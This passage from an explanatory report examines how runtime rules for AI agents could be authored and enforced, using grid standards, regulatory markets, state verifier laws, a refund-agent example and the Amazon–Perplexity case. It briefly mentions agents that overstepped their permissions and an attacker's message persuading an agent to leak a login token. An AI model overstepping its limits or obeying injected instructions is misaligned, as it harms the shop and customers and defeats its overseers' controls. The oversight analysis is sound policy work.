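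Neither document enforces anything from outside the model. If Claude misreads the shop's limit and proposes a forbidden refund, the constitution cannot stop the payment. Anthropic's log of agents that overstepped is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

Claude Code's settings have layers too, and here software does enforce some of them. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all permission prompts. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. If a customer has applied Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, sessions start with manual approval by default, but developers can still switch to auto mode.

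### Power-grid standards

Security standards for the US electric grid are the clearest example of write-and-approve. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts the standards with engineers from the industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves each standard or sends it back. Grid standards were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Two years later, Congress passed a law that made them binding once FERC approves them.

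FERC can't rewrite a standard itself, but it can order NERC to fix a specific problem. The first cybersecurity standards let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply. FERC approved the standards in January 2008 but told NERC to remove that phrase, because a utility could have used it to excuse almost anything. NERC removed it in the next version. A similar phrase in a standard for agents would let a shop justify any refund limit.

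The process can take months or years. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation in April 2013, FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014, NERC submitted one within 90 days, and FERC approved it that November. A standard for monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks, ordered in January 2023, wasn't approved until June 2025, and utilities then had several more years to comply. A vendor may release several generations of models in that time.

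The US Defense Department's security guides also combine a vendor's draft with official approval, but they cover products the department itself uses. FERC's approval binds private companies, and in 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards.

The arrangement seems to suit the mechanism that enforces runtime rules well. An industry body could draft a requirement that agents stop when the policy engine crashes, and an agency could return the draft if it left out crashes of the classifier. The arrangement would suit refund limits much less, because they differ from shop to shop. Grid companies are few enough for a regulator to list, but almost any business can deploy an agent, so an agency would probably do better to bind the vendors of agent platforms rather than the shops.

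### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Each company chooses its regulator, which may be a business or a non-profit. The regulator's authority comes partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government, which authorises it to impose requirements or collect fines.

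The government might require that refund agents send no more than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong person. One licensed regulator could meet this target with a strict rule pack, and another with looser rules and constant testing. A shop would choose whichever regulator suited its business. The regulators could change their rules every week without asking a legislature, as long as the results stayed within the target.

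The danger is that shops will choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, answers that regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because each must show that it achieves the outcomes the government requires to get and keep a licence. This works only if the government can measure those outcomes. Wrong payments can be counted, although some victims never notice them. Confidential facts that an agent has leaked in a summary are much harder to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

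How a government pays the regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators adjust their behaviour to each other. In the model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to behave well when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch little, earn little and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. The model shows how such a market could fail, but not how often it would.

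No US state has created a full regulatory market. Several have passed laws on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI systems:

| State | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Criteria for designating verifiers, and a register of AI auditors | Signed in September; criteria due by 1 January 2028 and the register by 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut | Pilot with up to five verifiers | Passed; takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031 |
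| Illinois | Yearly outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful models | Passed; audits are compulsory |
| Virginia | Study of how to license verifiers | Signed in April; lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027 |
| Ohio | Licence for verifiers | Still in a House committee in May |

An early version of California's main law would have made courts presume that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped that presumption. In August they also removed a proposed state commission and the provisions for the state to write safety standards. The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to have an audit, but it makes an audit that followed an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Verifiers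 may take payment from the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The Business Software Alliance (2026) still opposed the bill after the August changes. It objected that the bill set no minimum experience for verifiers and did not specify who identifies the standards that courts should consider. It also predicted that companies would buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court. The first two objections are sound, but the third describes an effect that supporters of the law probably want. OpenAI belongs to the alliance but supported the bill and its companion, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

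Connecticut's pilot departs from Hadfield and Clark's proposal by letting each applicant to become a verifier propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes verification organisations, instead describes the state as setting the safety goals. The state keeps some control because it chooses among the applicants, but a verifier that defines the risk and then certifies companies against its own definition has taken over much of the government's job.

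Independence is also hard to secure when the work is expensive. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the hack of the AI company Hugging Face using $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI had paid for, even though OpenAI's own system was under investigation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition compares verifiers to accounting firms and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's false accounts, as evidence that auditors have a lot to lose. That risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts.

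These laws mostly create roles for checking rules rather than writing them. A verifier in Connecticut could decide that an agent's refund controls are inadequate, but someone else would still have to write better ones.

### One refund under four sets of rules

Suppose a shop's refund agent works under four rules, each from a different author:

| Author | Rule |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Never send a password or login token outside the system |
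| Card industry | Never show or store a full card number in readable form |
| Legislature | Record every tool call, with all its inputs, before it runs |
| Operator | Allow refunds only below $500 |

The logging law is invented, because the EU's AI Act wouldn't normally treat a refund agent as high-risk. The card rule is a simplified version of one in PCI DSS.

A customer returns a coat and asks for $450 back. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The amount is below the operator's $500 limit, which the vendor could not have guessed. The call contains no password or card number, and the host records it. After the refund goes through, the agent emails a confirmation that shows only the last four digits of the card. If an attacker's message had persuaded the agent to add the shop's login token to that email, the vendor's rule would have stopped it. The operator might never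 have thought to write such a rule.

The rules also need different software. Cedar can compare an amount with 500, but AWS lists as a limitation that it lacks regular expressions, the usual way to describe a text pattern. A Cedar rule therefore can't recognise a 16-digit card number inside a longer message, so another program has to find the number and report it to Cedar. Whoever supplies that program partly decides what the card industry's rule means in practice.

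### When two rules conflict

The next customer also wants $450 but pastes a full card number into the chat. The agent copies the message into the refund tool's "reason" field. The logging law and the card rule are both sensible, but their authors never tested them together. The law now requires the host to record the number, and the card rule forbids it.

Suppose the engine follows Cedar's order, in which a ban beats any permission. It blocks the log entry, and because the law doesn't allow an unrecorded refund, the refund fails too. The advantage of this order is that nobody has to rank the authors, and no author can cancel another's ban. But it gives every author a veto, including the one who knows least about the shop. Here, the veto stops a customer from getting the $450 the shop owes them.

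Ranking the authors gets the refund paid. If the law comes first, the host logs the full card number, which breaks the shop's contract with its bank and, after a year, leaves the shop with a file of card numbers that thieves would want. If the card rule comes first, the shop keeps the number out of the log and breaks the law. A ranking is quick and predictable, but it settles every conflict between two authors the same way, even when the lower-ranked author has the better rule for the case.

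The engine could also escalate the refund to a person, who can read the message and see that the card number is irrelevant. But if 200 customers a day paste in their card numbers and each case takes three minutes to review, the shop needs ten hours of staff time a day. The reviewers would also soon approve these cases without reading them, as Claude Code's users did.

The best solution is for the host to change the action by masking all but the last four digits of the card number before it records or sends the message. Microsoft's specification allows this kind of redaction. The refund then goes through with a useful log and no exposed card number. However, the legislature would have to accept a masked number as a complete record, so somebody has to check with it or its regulator before the shop relies on this.

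Letting a ban override a conflicting rule is a sensible default for a shop when nobody foresaw the conflict, because a late refund is much easier to put right than a stolen card number. The same default could be dangerous in a hospital, where a blocked order for medicine may do more harm than a badly kept log.

### How false blocks add up

Adding authors also makes the whole system stricter, even if none of them writes an especially strict rule. Suppose that each set of rules wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, independently of the others, and that a task takes 50 steps. With *n* sets of rules, the chance that the task finishes without a false block is:

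0.99⁵⁰ⁿ

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements:

| Sets of rules | Tasks finished without a false block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 13% |

For 61% of such tasks to finish undisturbed again with four sets of rules, each author would have to cut its rate of false blocks to about 0.25%. If all four sets matched auto mode's rate of 0.4%, only 45% of the tasks would finish undisturbed. Each author could truthfully report a low error rate while the shop's staff found the agent almost unusable.

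The real figure could be better for several reasons. Rules from different authors may wrongly block the same actions, and if all four sets had exactly the same errors, the figure would be 61% again. An agent can often find another way to finish after a block. Most rules also don't apply to most steps. For example, a ban on exposing card numbers would not block a search for a delivery date.

Extra authors should also catch more dangerous actions. If four independent sets of rules each missed 20% of them, only 0.16% would get past all four. But authors who learn from the same lists of known attacks will tend to miss the same actions. In Anthropic's experiment, adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped hardly any additional dangerous commands.

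An author's rules should therefore cover a narrow subject that the author knows well. If the vendor, the card industry and the shop each write a general rule about suspicious payments, false blocks will add up and protection may hardly improve. Someone also has to measure the combined rate of false blocks on real tasks, and the operator is the obvious choice because only the operator runs all the rules together.

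### The owners of websites and services

Rules may also come from other companies whose websites and services an agent uses. Those companies may want to limit what the agent does or keep it out.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The assistant had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

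Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a website could block a third party even though users had given that party their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) noted that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Comet from the site.

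The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. It concluded that, under the law, it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

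Amazon was in effect asking the court to put its ban above the customer's permission. The court didn't decide which should take priority in general, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed the site. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court also limited its ruling to the evidence before it and left open whether an agent's maker could be liable under other laws. The case has gone back to the district court, so Amazon could still win with different evidence or a different claim.

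A website can still enforce rules on its own servers, whatever the courts decide. A payment processor, for example, can refuse any refund larger than the original purchase. That rule works even if the shop's agent finds a way around the gateway, because the money has to come through the processor. But the processor sees only the refund request, not the forged message the agent may have read two steps earlier, so its rules can't replace the shop's.

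Website owners also have their own interests. Amazon has a shopping assistant that competes with Comet, and a customer who shops through an outside agent may see fewer of Amazon's adverts. A rule that admits only the site's own agent needs a much better justification than one that protects the site by slowing down agents placing hundreds of orders a minute.

### Whether anyone is answerable

The most common objection to shared authorship is that it lets everyone blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. When a customer's refund fails, three parties could each truthfully blame another: the shop blames the vendor's software, the vendor blames a card industry rule, and the card industry blames the shop for setting up the rule badly.

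Defenders of shared authorship reply that every rule can carry its owner's name, as Koch recommends. The engine would record which rule blocked the refund, and the shop could look up who wrote it, who approved it and how to ask for a change. Electric grid standards show that this can work with two authors, and their record is better than the one many companies keep of rules they wrote alone. NERC files its reasons for a draft, and FERC publishes its reasons for accepting it or sending it back, so anyone who objects to a standard can tell which of them to challenge.

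Naming each rule's owner helps when one rule causes the harm. In the example of the pasted card number, though, the logging law and the card rule each have an owner, and both owners can defend what they wrote. The refund failed because the two rules were combined and somebody decided that bans should take precedence. If the engine denies by default, a refund can also fail because no rule permits it, and then there is no rule to record in the log.

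The operator should therefore own the combination of rules, the default verdict and the order of precedence, even if it wrote none of the rules, because it chose to run them together and can test them on its own traffic. The customer then has one company to ask, and that company can't avoid answering by naming someone else. The operator needn't bear every loss, since a vendor or another author may owe it compensation.

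A rule's owner also needs the power to change it. A shop assistant named beside the card industry's ban can explain the ban but can't change it. For such rules, the record should name someone at the organisation that wrote the text and give a date by which that person has to answer. Even then, a vendor's support desk may never reply to a small shop unless a contract or a law sets the deadline.
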